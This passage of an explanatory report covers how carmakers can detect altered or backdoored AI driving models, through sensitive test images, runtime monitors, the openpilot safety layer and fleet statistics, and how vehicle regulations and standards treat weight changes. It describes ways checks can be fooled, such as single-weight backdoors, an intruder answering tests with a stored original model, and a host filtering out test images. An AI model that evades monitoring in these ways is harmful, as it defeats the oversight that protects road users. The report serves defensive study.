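Engineers are more likely to detect a changed model if they test it with images on which the original model is almost undecided, because a small change in the weights can then change the answer. *VerIDeep* (2018) proposed an early version of these sensitive test images. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of making them, using 270 altered image classifiers. The table shows how often answers changed for ordinary images and for the most sensitive kind. These rates determine how many images are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed answer, assuming each image has an independent chance.

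| Change to the model | Ordinary images: answers changed | Images needed | Sensitive images: answers changed | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight retraining of the last layer | 0.24% | About 1,250 | 21% | 13 |
| Up to five flipped bits | 2.3% | About 130 | 48% | 5 |
| Backdoor added by retraining | 6.4% | About 45 | 79% | 2 |
| Weights stored with fewer digits | 21% | 13 | 66% | 3 |

This backdoor was easier to catch than the one in the example because the team retrained the whole network, which also changed its outputs on ordinary inputs. An attacker who changes a single weight, as in OneFlip, can avoid most of that side effect.

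A carmaker can make the test stricter by comparing the model's raw scores instead of its final answers. OneFlip's altered weight slightly changes the scores on ordinary images, usually without changing the final answer, and an exact comparison would reveal the difference. But the comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the carmaker recorded the reference scores.

If the stored answers arrive in the same package as the model, a model meant for another car will pass because it is checked against its own answers. The carmaker should therefore sign the answers separately for each vehicle type. The test images should enter the software where camera images normally do, or the test will miss a wrong camera order. Repeated weight checksums are needed to detect a bit that flips after the start-up test.

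None of this stops an intruder who controls the driving computer and has kept a copy of the original model. The intruder can use the original to answer the tests and the altered model to drive. If the tests always use the same images, the intruder can store the right answers instead of keeping a copy.

Sending each car new test images by radio would help only if the intruder couldn't recognise them. Hoque and colleagues studied this problem for models that a company runs on somebody else's servers. They trained software to pick out sensitive test images, meaning those whose answers tend to change when the model is altered. It found 96% to 100% of them when it had learned from images made by the same method. A dishonest host could also run each image through the original model and one altered model and flag any disagreement, because the most sensitive images got a different answer from 49%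 of altered models, compared with 7% for ordinary images.

After this filtering, an inspector needed at least 2,589 sensitive images to have a 95% chance of seeing ten changed answers, but only 221 ordinary ones. Hoque and colleagues then designed images that were harder to recognise but barely more sensitive than ordinary images. A carmaker that fears an intruder would therefore do better to send many ordinary road scenes. Known-answer tests are best suited to catching process defects and careless substitutions.

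### Comparing the output with other evidence

A runtime monitor, unlike a start-up test, checks the model's output while the car is driving. It can use simple physics to find errors. For example, if a detector places a pedestrian 20 metres from where it placed the same person a tenth of a second earlier, the person would have had to move at 200 metres per second, so at least one position is wrong.

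Another sensor can check the model independently. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) describes a monitor that takes the position, size and heading of an object the model has reported, calculates the radar points such an object should produce, and measures how far they are from the points the radar received. This can reveal that a car the model reported isn't there. But the calculation starts from a reported object, so it can't directly check for pedestrians the model has missed.

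A second model can reveal some missed objects. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), researchers fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with one model that used camera images and another that used lidar. The camera model classified a poster as a truck, while the lidar model found no vehicle there. The disagreement was a useful warning but didn't show which model was wrong.

Two models can also make the same mistake. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a test drive at 25 mph in which every model being compared missed a stop sign. A monitor that checked only for disagreement between models would not have detected the error. The risk is probably higher if both models come from the same supplier or were trained on the same doctored recordings.

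Missed objects are dangerous even when they soon reappear. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that when the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, the car following it crashed in 27.3% of highway runs. The controller treated the returning vehicle as a new object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. A monitor that kept a record of the vehicle could have flagged its disappearance as unlikely.

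Other monitors estimate the danger of the whole situation. The simplest calculates time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, compared this method with a neural network that reads messages from a driving system's perception, prediction, planning and control software. They ran Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator and counted how many frames each monitor flagged in the three seconds before a collision. They set the alarm thresholds to allow false alarms on about 5% of safe frames.

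When other vehicles cut in on a highway, time to collision flagged none of the dangerous frames, while the neural network flagged 49%. At an intersection without protected turns, time to collision flagged 35% and the neural network flagged 65%. The neural network gave some warning before all 25 highway crashes, typically 4.2 seconds ahead, and before 98 of the 99 intersection crashes, typically 2.8 seconds ahead. Time to collision gave some warning before all 99 intersection crashes, but typically only 1.1 seconds ahead.

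A 5% false-alarm rate is less modest than it sounds. The software produced 20 frames a second, so a car would get

20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm per second

on average. The team also tried requiring three dangerous frames in a row, but 61% of the highway drives that the monitor then flagged still ended without a collision. These were deliberately risky scenarios, so ordinary driving might cause fewer alarms. Cheng and colleagues also did not test an altered driving model. Their monitor relies on Apollo's own list of obstacles, and if a wrong model left a pedestrian off that list, the monitor wouldn't know about the pedestrian either.

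Recordings of real driving give a better estimate of everyday false alarms. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tested a runtime monitor on city scenes without traffic conflicts, and the monitor triggered twice in 5.86 minutes, or about 20 times an hour. On highway recordings from another data set, it triggered 60 times in eight minutes, or 450 times an hour. Both samples are short, but the difference suggests that carmakers need to test a monitor on every kind of road where the car will use it.

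Many real errors don't need an alarm at all. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rated errors by their effect on the car, including how hard it would have to brake for an object it had missed. For a stationary object, the required braking is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance. At 20 metres per second, a stopped car 100 metres away requires

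20<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 100) = 2 m/s²,

which is gentle, but at 25 metres it requires 8 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road. On two sets of real recordings, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds the team had chosen. A monitor that ignored such errors would interrupt the driver less often, but it could also overlook the first signs of a wrong model. The car could record them for the manufacturer instead.

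### Limits that don't depend on the model

A carmaker can put a separate safety layer between the model and the controls to block extreme commands, regardless of the model's output. In openpilot, a well-documented example, the driving model runs on one computer, and a small interface device called the panda controls which messages reach the car's internal network.

The panda starts in a silent mode and sends nothing until the software selects a safety mode, according to opendbc, the software project that contains the safety code. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, by openpilot's maker comma.ai, says the panda then allows control messages only after the driver has switched on cruise control. Pressing the brake pedal must always stop these messages. comma.ai says none of this depends on the neural network, so users may change the model as long as they don't change the panda's code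 or the driver monitoring.

The panda also limits how strongly openpilot can act. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives its limits as 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for braking. Comma.ai's *Safety* page says that openpilot's steering follows international standards, which still let it move the car one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. One of them, ISO 11270 for lane-keeping systems, has an example limit of 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration, according to iTeh Standards' *Intelligent transport systems*.

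Many harmful commands stay within these limits. The table shows what a wrong model could do in the 2.5 seconds that Chen and colleagues assume a driver takes, on average, to react.

| Wrong request | Result within the limits |
|---|---|
| Steer towards the next lane | A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, crosses the line in under 0.9 seconds |
| Accelerate towards a stopped car | Speed rises by 18 km/h in 2.5 seconds |
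| Brake for nothing | Speed falls by about 32 km/h in 2.5 seconds, with a risk that the car behind hits it |
| Do nothing about a pedestrian | The car continues at the same speed |

Failure to brake is the most serious gap, because the panda can block a command but can't supply a missing one. Doing nothing is safe only if the driver is watching and has time to act, though comma.ai argues that it is always safe in a system that the driver supervises. The limits also restrict a correct model. From 50 mph, a car braking at the 3.5 m/s² limit needs about 71 metres to stop, compared with 31 metres at 8 m/s².

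Chen and colleagues tested how much such layers help by running openpilot in a simulator and replacing its model's outputs with either a wrong distance to the car ahead or a slightly wrong path. They meant to imitate the effect of deceptive stickers, but a wrong model could produce the same outputs. Without any protection, every run ended in a crash or with the car out of its lane. The table shows the share of these accidents that each protection prevented.

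| Protection | Wrong distance | Wrong path |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driver | 40% | 48% |
| Driver and panda-style limits | 45% | 46% |
| Emergency braking that uses the same false data | 19% | 40% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% |
| Driver, limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% |

The limits barely changed the number of accidents. Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented far more accidents when the model gave a wrong distance, but nearly half the accidents caused by a wrong path still happened with every protection active. A carmaker that uses the same model for emergency braking and cruise control loses most of the benefit of emergency braking.

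The protections could also interfere with one another. When Chen and colleagues falsified both the distance and the path, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but all the protections together prevented only 52%. They attribute this to emergency braking, which overrode the driver. But without emergency braking, the driver and the limits together prevented only 38%, so the override can't be the whole explanation. The results come from a simulated driver with fixed reactions, and nobody has repeated the tests in a real car.

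An owner can also change the safety layer. Released versions of the panda's software disable the mode that lets every message through, but a user can compile a version that includes it. comma.ai threatens to ban people from its servers if they weaken the checks. The threat may discourage owners, but it wouldn't stop an attacker.

### Watching the whole fleet

A carmaker can collect counts of hard braking and of drivers taking over, along with each car's software version. Suppose a wrong model doubles the rate of some rare event from 1 to 2 per 100,000 km. After 100,000 km, one event or two would mean very little. Over D times that distance, the carmaker expects D events from a sound model and 2D from the wrong one. Such counts typically vary by about their square root, so to keep the risk of a false alarm and the risk of missing the fault each near 5%, the fleet needs

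2D − D ≥ 1.645 × (√D + √(2D)),

which gives D ≈ 16, or 1.6 million km. By then the carmaker would expect 32 events instead of 16. If each car drives 40 km a day, the time needed depends on how many cars have the wrong model:

| Cars with the wrong model | Time to drive 1.6 million km |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 110 years |
| 100 | 400 days |
| 5,000 | 8 days |
| 500,000 | About 2 hours |

Fleet statistics can therefore detect a bad release quickly but will almost never detect a single altered car. They also detect the fault only after it has caused about 16 extra events, which is much more serious if the events are collisions than if they are hard braking.

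The calculation assumes that the carmaker knows the normal rate exactly. Weather and traffic change that rate, so it is safer to compare updated cars with similar cars that still have the old model. The event counts in both groups then vary by chance, so each group has to drive about 2.7 million km. A carmaker that tests 100 kinds of event at the 5% level would get about five false alarms in every round of checks. Reducing the false-alarm risk to 0.1% for each kind raises the distance from 1.6 to 2.9 million km if the normal rate is known.

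Version reports let the carmaker detect a wrong model much sooner. If 1% of a 500,000-car fleet has the wrong model and the carmaker can't tell which cars they are, the average rate rises only from 1 to 1.01 per 100,000 km. Detecting that increase would take about 11 billion km of driving, or a year and a half. If the reports identify those 5,000 cars, detection takes eight days. An attacker who falsifies the version reports removes this advantage.

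A carmaker can act quickly on an obvious fault, as Tesla did in October 2021. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), a new release interrupted communication between two chips when a car woke from certain standby modes. The neural networks that process video then ran inconsistently and could miscalculate other vehicles' speeds, which caused needless collision warnings and emergency braking. Customers began to complain the morning after the release. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On the others, it switched off the affected functions, restored an earlier version, or did both.

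Tesla identified 11,728 affected cars from its release records and began sending a correction the next day. It had received 39 reports that were or might be related and knew of no crashes or injuries. Tesla didn't say in the filing that the networks' weights were wrong, but a faulty model could cause the same symptoms. Drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason, but if the car misses a cyclist and the driver brakes first, the driver might never notice the mistake.

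### Handing over, slowing or stopping

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the car can hand control to the driver, though a robotaxi may not have one. At 108 km/h, a car travels 75 metres in the 2.5 seconds a driver might take to react. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, drivers who reacted in one second prevented 78% of the accidents that a wrong path would have caused, compared with 40% for those who took 3.5 seconds. Drivers would probably react more slowly if false alarms were frequent, because they would learn to ignore the alarms.

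A second model could take over from a wrong one, but it must itself drive well. Chen and colleagues tested a small neural network that received correct sensor data and took over when its commands differed too much from openpilot's. When openpilot had the wrong distance to the car ahead, the network cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%. But the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66% of runs, up from 17.5%.

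Slowing down gives the driver and other safety systems more time, though it can surprise the traffic behind. Stopping removes the danger of driving with a wrong model, but the car may stop in a dangerous place. In 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis halted in Wuhan, China, because of what police called a system malfunction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries.

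A stopped fleet can also obstruct emergency services. When a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis were supposed to treat each junction as a four-way stop, but many stood still, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The Ukrainian site GSMinfo, summarising a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. One robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo's remote staff could normally help a stuck car, but they had too many requests that day, and people had to move about 60 cars by hand.

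Neither incident involved a wrong model, as far as the reports show. But if a carmaker sent one to a whole fleet, monitors could stop thousands of cars within minutes of each other, and an attacker might set off the same response on purpose. Pulling over would be safer than stopping in a lane, but the car would have to see the roadside and any cyclists there without relying on the suspect model, so it needs a second way to perceive the road.

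## What do vehicle regulations and standards require?

Two United Nations regulations apply even when only the weights of a vehicle's AI model change. Such a change is the hardest for a regulator to deal with, because the car's documented parts, programs and functions stay the same. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to protect vehicle software and data from attackers, and Regulation 156 treats new weights as a software update. Neither requires manufacturers to have an authority test every new set of weights.

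### Regulation 155: protecting the model from attackers

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cyber security management system. This system is the set of processes it uses to find and treat risks during development and production and for as long as the cars are in use. The manufacturer must then assess the risks to each vehicle type and show how it has protected against them.

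The regulation does not mention AI models, neural networks or weights. Annex 5, its list of threats, refers to vehicle "data/code", which on any ordinary reading includes a file of weights. The annex also lists possible effects of an attack, including "Software altered but no operational effects", which fits a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared.

The table matches the most relevant threats to changes in a model.

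| Threat in Annex 5 | Example involving a model | Mitigation in Annex 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Staff abuse their access to back-end servers | A release engineer swaps the file on the update server | Controls that minimise insider attacks |
| 6.3 Replay attack that downgrades software | An attacker restores a model that overlooks cyclists | The vehicle checks the authenticity and integrity of messages |
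| 12.1 and 12.2 Compromised remote or local update procedure | An intruder or a workshop installs a fabricated model | Secure update procedures |
| 12.3 Manipulation before the update process | An intruder alters the weights before signing | Secure update procedures |
| 12.4 Compromised keys of the software provider | A thief signs a different model | Controls on key storage |
| 23.1 Fabricated control software | Someone with root access overwrites the model | Access control for data and code |
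| 25.1 Falsified settings of key functions | Someone changes the camera order | Access control for data and code |
| 27.1 Compromised parts or supplies | A supplier delivers a backdoored model | Good practice in software and hardware development |

Two of these mitigations are weak against the threats they are listed for. Checking authenticity and integrity doesn't by itself stop a downgrade to an old, genuinely signed model. Secure update procedures don't help if the weights were already wrong when the manufacturer signed them, as the SolarWinds code was. Where a listed mitigation is insufficient, the regulation requires the manufacturer to use another appropriate measure. That could be a version check in the car for the downgrade, and a second, independent build for weights that were wrong before signing.

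Annex 5 has no entry for poisoned training data. Its insider threat concerns servers "related to vehicles in the field", which may not include a data centre used to train future AI models. A carmaker could treat poisoned data as a case of entry 12.3 or 27.1, and must in any case consider "any other relevant risk". But an authority might not refuse approval to a manufacturer that had overlooked the problem, because the grounds for refusal specifically mention only the listed threats.

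The authority also tests a vehicle, but it checks only a sample of the protections, mainly those against risks that the manufacturer's risk assessment rates as high. Manufacturers often use the standard ISO/SAE 21434 for this assessment. If a manufacturer rates tampering with the AI model as a low risk, the authority may never test the protection against it.

After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring cars on the road and be able to detect attacks from their data and logs. It must report to the authority at least once a year and deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define in days or weeks. It must also make it possible to analyse attacks afterwards. A Rowhammer attack might leave no evidence except a log of memory errors.

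A manufacturer must notify the authority of a legitimate modification, such as a change to the weights, if it affects the vehicle type's cybersecurity or the documents the manufacturer submitted. Retraining a pedestrian detector normally affects neither, but changing how the car checks the model's signature probably affects at least one.

For vehicle types first approved before 1 July 2024 (1 July 2029 for motorcycles and other light vehicles), a manufacturer may use another appropriate measure if a listed measure is technically not feasible. This could matter for cars built without secure boot.

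Annex 5 includes devices that people plug into the diagnostic port, but the manufacturer must guard against them. Owners are subject to national law, as the suspects in South Korea are. A mistake such as Rivian's wrong build is mostly outside Regulation 155 because it was not an attack.

### Regulation 156: new weights as a software update

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) covers this kind of mistake as well as attacks on updates. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and applies to vehicles that permit software updates. It defines software as the part of an electronic control system that "consists of digital data and instruction". Weights are digital data, so a package containing only new weights is a software update. The regulation also counts changes to configuration parameters, such as the camera order, as updates.

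Before sending out new weights, the manufacturer must identify the target vehicles and confirm that the update suits their last known hardware and software. This should prevent a van from receiving an AI model meant for a saloon, provided the records include camera height. The manufacturer must also protect the update from manipulation before updating begins. This requirement applies to the build system more directly than the mitigations in Regulation 155 do. For each update, the manufacturer must record that the software passed verification and validation.

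Regulation 156 requires a car to be able to restore the previous software version, or enter a safe state, if an update fails or stops halfway. It doesn't cover a bit flipped in working memory, because no update has taken place.

Like Regulation 155, Regulation 156 requires a certificate for the manufacturer's processes, valid for up to three years. If the certificate expires, the authority may withdraw its approval of the vehicle types concerned under Regulation 155, whereas existing approvals stay valid under Regulation 156.

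### What the software identification number reveals

An inspector needs a way to find out which approved software a car is running. Regulation 156 provides for an identifier, the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN). The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so R152SWIN identifies the software that matters for approval under Regulation 152, which covers automatic emergency braking. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, together with "integrity validation data" such as hashes.

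The number changes only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Suppose a carmaker releases three versions of a detector used for emergency braking, and someone later tampers with the second. The hashes and numbers in this example are invented.

| Model in the car | Hash | Does it need an extended approval? | R152SWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3f | Approved with the car | A1 |
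| Version 2, retrained | 8c | No | A1 |
| Version 3, with a change that affects approval | d2 | Yes | A2 |
| Version 2 after tampering | 5e | Nobody has assessed it | A1 |

An inspector who reads A1 can't tell version 1, version 2 and the altered copy apart. Comparing the installed file's hash with the register would expose the altered copy, because the register lists only 3f and 8c under A1. But the regulation requires only that the identifier be readable through the diagnostic port, or the software version if the car doesn't store the identifier. It doesn't require the car to reveal its model's hash.

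The manufacturer must be able to give the register to authorities, including for recalls and periodic inspections. An inspection centre could therefore compare hashes if it had a trustworthy way to get the hash from the car. The manufacturer must have a process for checking that the versions in a car match the RXSWIN, but this process will also miss tampering if it compares only version names.

### When new weights reopen an approval

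The manufacturer must first assess whether an update affects a type-approved system, changes any parameter used in the approval, or adds, alters or enables a function. It must also consider whether the original test results still cover the vehicle. If the update affects the vehicle type's technical performance or the required documents, the manufacturer notifies the authority. The authority can accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for a further test report.

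These questions are easier to answer for ordinary code. If a programmer changes the text of a warning message, an engineer can usually show that the braking code is unchanged. Retraining a detector, however, may change every weight, including those that produced the approval test results. The function is still emergency braking and the approved parameters may be identical, but nobody can tell from the list of changes whether the car will still brake for the test dummy. A cautious manufacturer would repeat the approval tests on the new model before deciding that the old results still apply.

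Regulation 156 sets no threshold for when a model update needs approval, such as a number of changed weights or a loss of accuracy. A number of changed weights would be a poor threshold, since OneFlip planted a backdoor by changing only one. The manufacturer has to document the purpose of every update, the systems it may affect, and whether it sought approval. The authority can later inspect the manufacturer's reasoning, but the model may have been on the road for months by then.

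A manufacturer must make the same assessment when it enables a function that was switched off at the time of approval, even if the weights do not change.

### The 2025 amendments and the questions they raised

In November 2025, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for these rules, adopted the 01 series of amendments to Regulation 156. The vote was 42 to none, according to *UN R156* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules. The main change is that the RXSWIN becomes mandatory, as the remit of the UN working group on cybersecurity and updates, reproduced on GlobalAutoRegs, confirms. The 2024 proposal on the same site would have let countries phase out registration of new vehicles without an RXSWIN by 2028.

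The revision probably took effect in June 2026, because GlobalAutoRegs reports that another amendment from the same session took effect on 4 June. A mandatory RXSWIN makes approved software easier to trace, but it still does not show whether a copy of that software has been altered.

One question still open in 2026 was which approvals need a number. According to a working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, every approval the manufacturer assesses during an update needs one, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. The paper also proposes that manufacturers declare software versions under each regulation, and no longer have to declare every version change. If these declarations were less frequent, an authority might not hear about a retrained model that left the approval unchanged.

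GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to add software identification to 13 regulations, including those on emergency braking, lane keeping and driver assistance. Manufacturers would have to give the testing organisations information on the hardware and software that influence performance. A model's weights clearly influence performance, so this requirement would cover them more directly than the present text does.

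The plan was still under discussion in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* lists suggestions to leave Regulation 155 out of the plan and to drop a requirement that automated lane keeping and driver assistance comply with the 01 series. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the carmakers' international association, OICA, doubted in February that adding the number to each regulation was worthwhile and warned of circular references.

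Countries also disagree about whether the same authority should certify a manufacturer's management system and approve its vehicles. Germany proposed this, reporting a case in which splitting the two tasks between authorities caused problems with assessment and enforcement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The UK objected that the change would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities. If the tasks are split, the authority judging a retrained model might never have examined the process used to release it.

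The working group may also propose categories of updates or a new numbering system for approvals. A category for retrained models would settle some of the uncertainty about weights, but none exists yet.

### Automated driving

New UN rules for self-driving cars put more emphasis on what happens after approval. They require an audited safety management system that covers the automated driving system's full life cycle, and manufacturers must show that their virtual tests are credible (UN News, 2026). The rules also rely heavily on in-service monitoring and on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough (GlobalAutoRegs). Changing the AI model's weights could invalidate some of that evidence, so a manufacturer would presumably have to revise the safety case even if the car's functions stayed the same.

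The regulation, which will probably be number 185, isn't binding yet. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless enough countries object within six months. The regulation won't cover ordinary driver assistance.

A presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) suggests that manufacturers should have an AI management system in addition to their management systems for safety, cybersecurity and updates. It would cover the data life cycle and model development, which Regulation 155 addresses only indirectly.

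### ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 24089

Unlike the UN regulations, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), explicitly covers the trained AI model. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can publish faster than a full standard. It is voluntary for manufacturers unless a customer requires it by contract.

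Its life cycle starts with safety requirements for the AI system and continues through design, testing and safety analysis to measures during operation. Data sets have their own life cycle, with separate steps for safety analysis, verification and maintenance. Another chapter covers confidence in development tools, which is relevant to compilers that change a model's behaviour.

After release, ISO expects manufacturers to collect field data, evaluate risks and periodically re-examine the argument that the system is safe. If they retrain the model, they are expected to re-validate it, re-approve it and then re-deploy it. The specification therefore covers changes to the weights alone. This internal re-approval doesn't replace the authority's decision under the UN regulations.

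Malicious changes fit the scope less well. It covers "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors", and neither it nor the table of contents mentions attacks. A bit flipped by radiation is a random hardware error, but if an attacker flips it, the manufacturer has to turn to its cybersecurity processes. Similarly, the safety team may treat mislabelled training images as a data error without checking whether someone mislabelled them on purpose. The safety and cybersecurity teams therefore need to share their findings.

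Few companies seem to have made ISO/PAS 8800 part of their routine practice. For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve people from industry and research. Some knew the specification well, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for following it. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common such procedures are, but the result is unsurprising because the specification dates only from December 2024. ISO already plans to revise it.

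ISO 24089 covers the engineering of software updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes it as the closest standard to Regulation 156. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the UN's guidance on Regulation 156 refers to the standard's 2023 edition but isn't mandatory. A manufacturer can use the standard to help show that it handles new model weights properly, but it still has to satisfy the approval authority.

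### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, but most don't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Under the European Commission's *Article 109*, in the version of 27 July 2026, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts certain acts under the EU's vehicle safety regulation. DATUREX's *Art. 107 AI Act* contains the same rule for the type-approval regulation. The existing authorities and approval procedures remain in place, according to a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*.

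The AI Act's requirements would fill a gap in vehicle law. Article 15, one of the articles the Commission must take into account, mentions data poisoning and model poisoning, and neither UN regulation mentions them. Until the Commission writes similar requirements into vehicle law, a carmaker that changes only a model's weights has no separate high-risk procedure to complete under the AI Act.

The Act's rules for high-risk products are changing. The law firm Orrick reports that the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which high-risk systems will have lighter obligations. This should matter less for cars, because few of those obligations apply to them directly.

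### China and the United States

China has two mandatory national standards that resemble the UN regulations, GB 44495-2024 on cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 on software updates. Both have applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will apply to existing types from 1 January 2028. GB 44495 is more specific than Regulation 155 about start-up. The vehicle's update system must either protect its root of trust, boot loader and firmware from tampering or fail to start normally if someone has altered them. This protects a separate file of model weights only if the manufacturer extends the start-up checks to it. GB 44496 requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates, so it covers an update that contains only weights.

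The US Commerce Department issued a rule on connected vehicles in January 2025 to keep certain Chinese and Russian technology out of passenger vehicles. Starting with model year 2027, the rule prohibits software for automated driving and for external connections if the supplier is under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The ban on connection hardware from such suppliers starts with model year 2030. Manufacturers and importers have to declare that they comply.

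The rule probably covers a driving network's weights as part of the vehicle's software, but it restricts them by who made them, not by whether anyone has altered them. It would therefore allow a backdoored model from a supplier in Michigan, while a Chinese supplier's model would be excluded even if it were sound. The rule also leaves out ordinary driver assistance, because it defines an automated driving system as one that can perform the whole driving task.

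The US rule exempts software that a covered supplier finished before 17 March 2026, provided no such supplier maintains or alters it afterwards. If a Chinese company retrained an exempt driving model after that date, the model would probably lose its exemption. The carmaker would need a provenance record to know about the retraining.

The table compares the rules. The European dates for the UN regulations come from the Vehicle Certification Agency and apply to cars, vans, lorries and buses in unlimited production.

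| Rule | Legal force | Scope | Does it reach a change to weights alone? | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in countries that apply it | Cybersecurity of vehicles with at least one control unit | Yes, if malicious; legitimate retraining only if it affects cybersecurity or its documents | EU: new types July 2022, existing types July 2024 |
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding in countries that apply it | Vehicles that permit software updates | Yes, as an update; the manufacturer first assesses the effect on approval | EU: new types July 2022 if updates affect approved features, all new types July 2024 |
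| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Not yet binding | Automated driving systems | Probably, through the safety case and monitoring | Six-month objection period from mid-2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Yes, for errors; attacks are not in its stated scope | December 2024 |
| ISO 24089 | Voluntary | Software update engineering | Yes, if delivered as an update | 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but mostly indirect for vehicles | AI safety components | Not directly; depends on future vehicle law | No date for vehicle-specific requirements |
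| GB 44495 and GB 44496 | Mandatory in China | Cybersecurity and software updates | Yes, through update integrity | New types January 2026, existing types January 2028 |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Binding in the United States | Connection systems and automated driving software | Only if a covered supplier makes the change | Software: model year 2027; hardware: model year 2030 |

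## How are the safety and security consequences rated?

Carmakers rate deliberate attacks and accidental faults with different methods. They rate attacks using threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), and these ratings largely determine which protections the approval authority tests under UN Regulation 155.

A TARA is usually based on ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard from ISO (2021) and the engineering society SAE International that is still in its first edition. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, point out that the standard specifies what analysts must rate but leaves much of the method to them. Two competent teams can therefore follow it and rate the same attack differently.

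### The steps of a TARA

Suppose a carmaker assesses the AI model that keeps a car in its lane. Its analysts work through eight steps:

1. They list the assets, meaning the things worth protecting, and the property of each that matters. Here the asset is the lane-keeping model and the property is integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the model without permission.
2. They describe a damage scenario, which is harm to a road user. For example, the car steers into oncoming traffic at 100 km/h.
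3. They describe a threat scenario that could cause this damage, such as someone replacing the model's weights.
4. They rate the impact of the damage.
5. They work out attack paths, the sequences of actions that would carry out the threat. One path is to open the driving computer, defeat secure boot and write an altered file.
6. They rate the feasibility of each path.
7. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).
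8. They decide how to treat the risk.

Analysts rate impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. For the lane-keeping model, a head-on crash would be severe for safety. The cost to the car's owner might be major, the loss of the lane-keeping function moderate, and the effect on privacy negligible. Some analysts keep a separate risk value for each category, and others use only the highest impact rating.

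A carmaker can avoid this risk by selling the car without lane keeping, reduce it with stronger start-up checks, share it with a supplier that agrees to take on part of the protection, or retain it. A carmaker that retains the risk on the basis of an assumption has to record the reasoning. *An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers* (Song, Woo and colleagues, 2026) adds that when one system's developers pass part of a risk to another system, the carmaker should check that the second system deals with it.

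### How analysts rate feasibility and risk

The most detailed of the standard's three example methods for feasibility adds up points for what an attacker needs, so a low total means an easy attack. Breier and Hou list the standard's example values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
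| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

Up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. If several paths lead to the same threat, analysts can use the easiest one.

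An example matrix then gives the risk value. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, reproduce it:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
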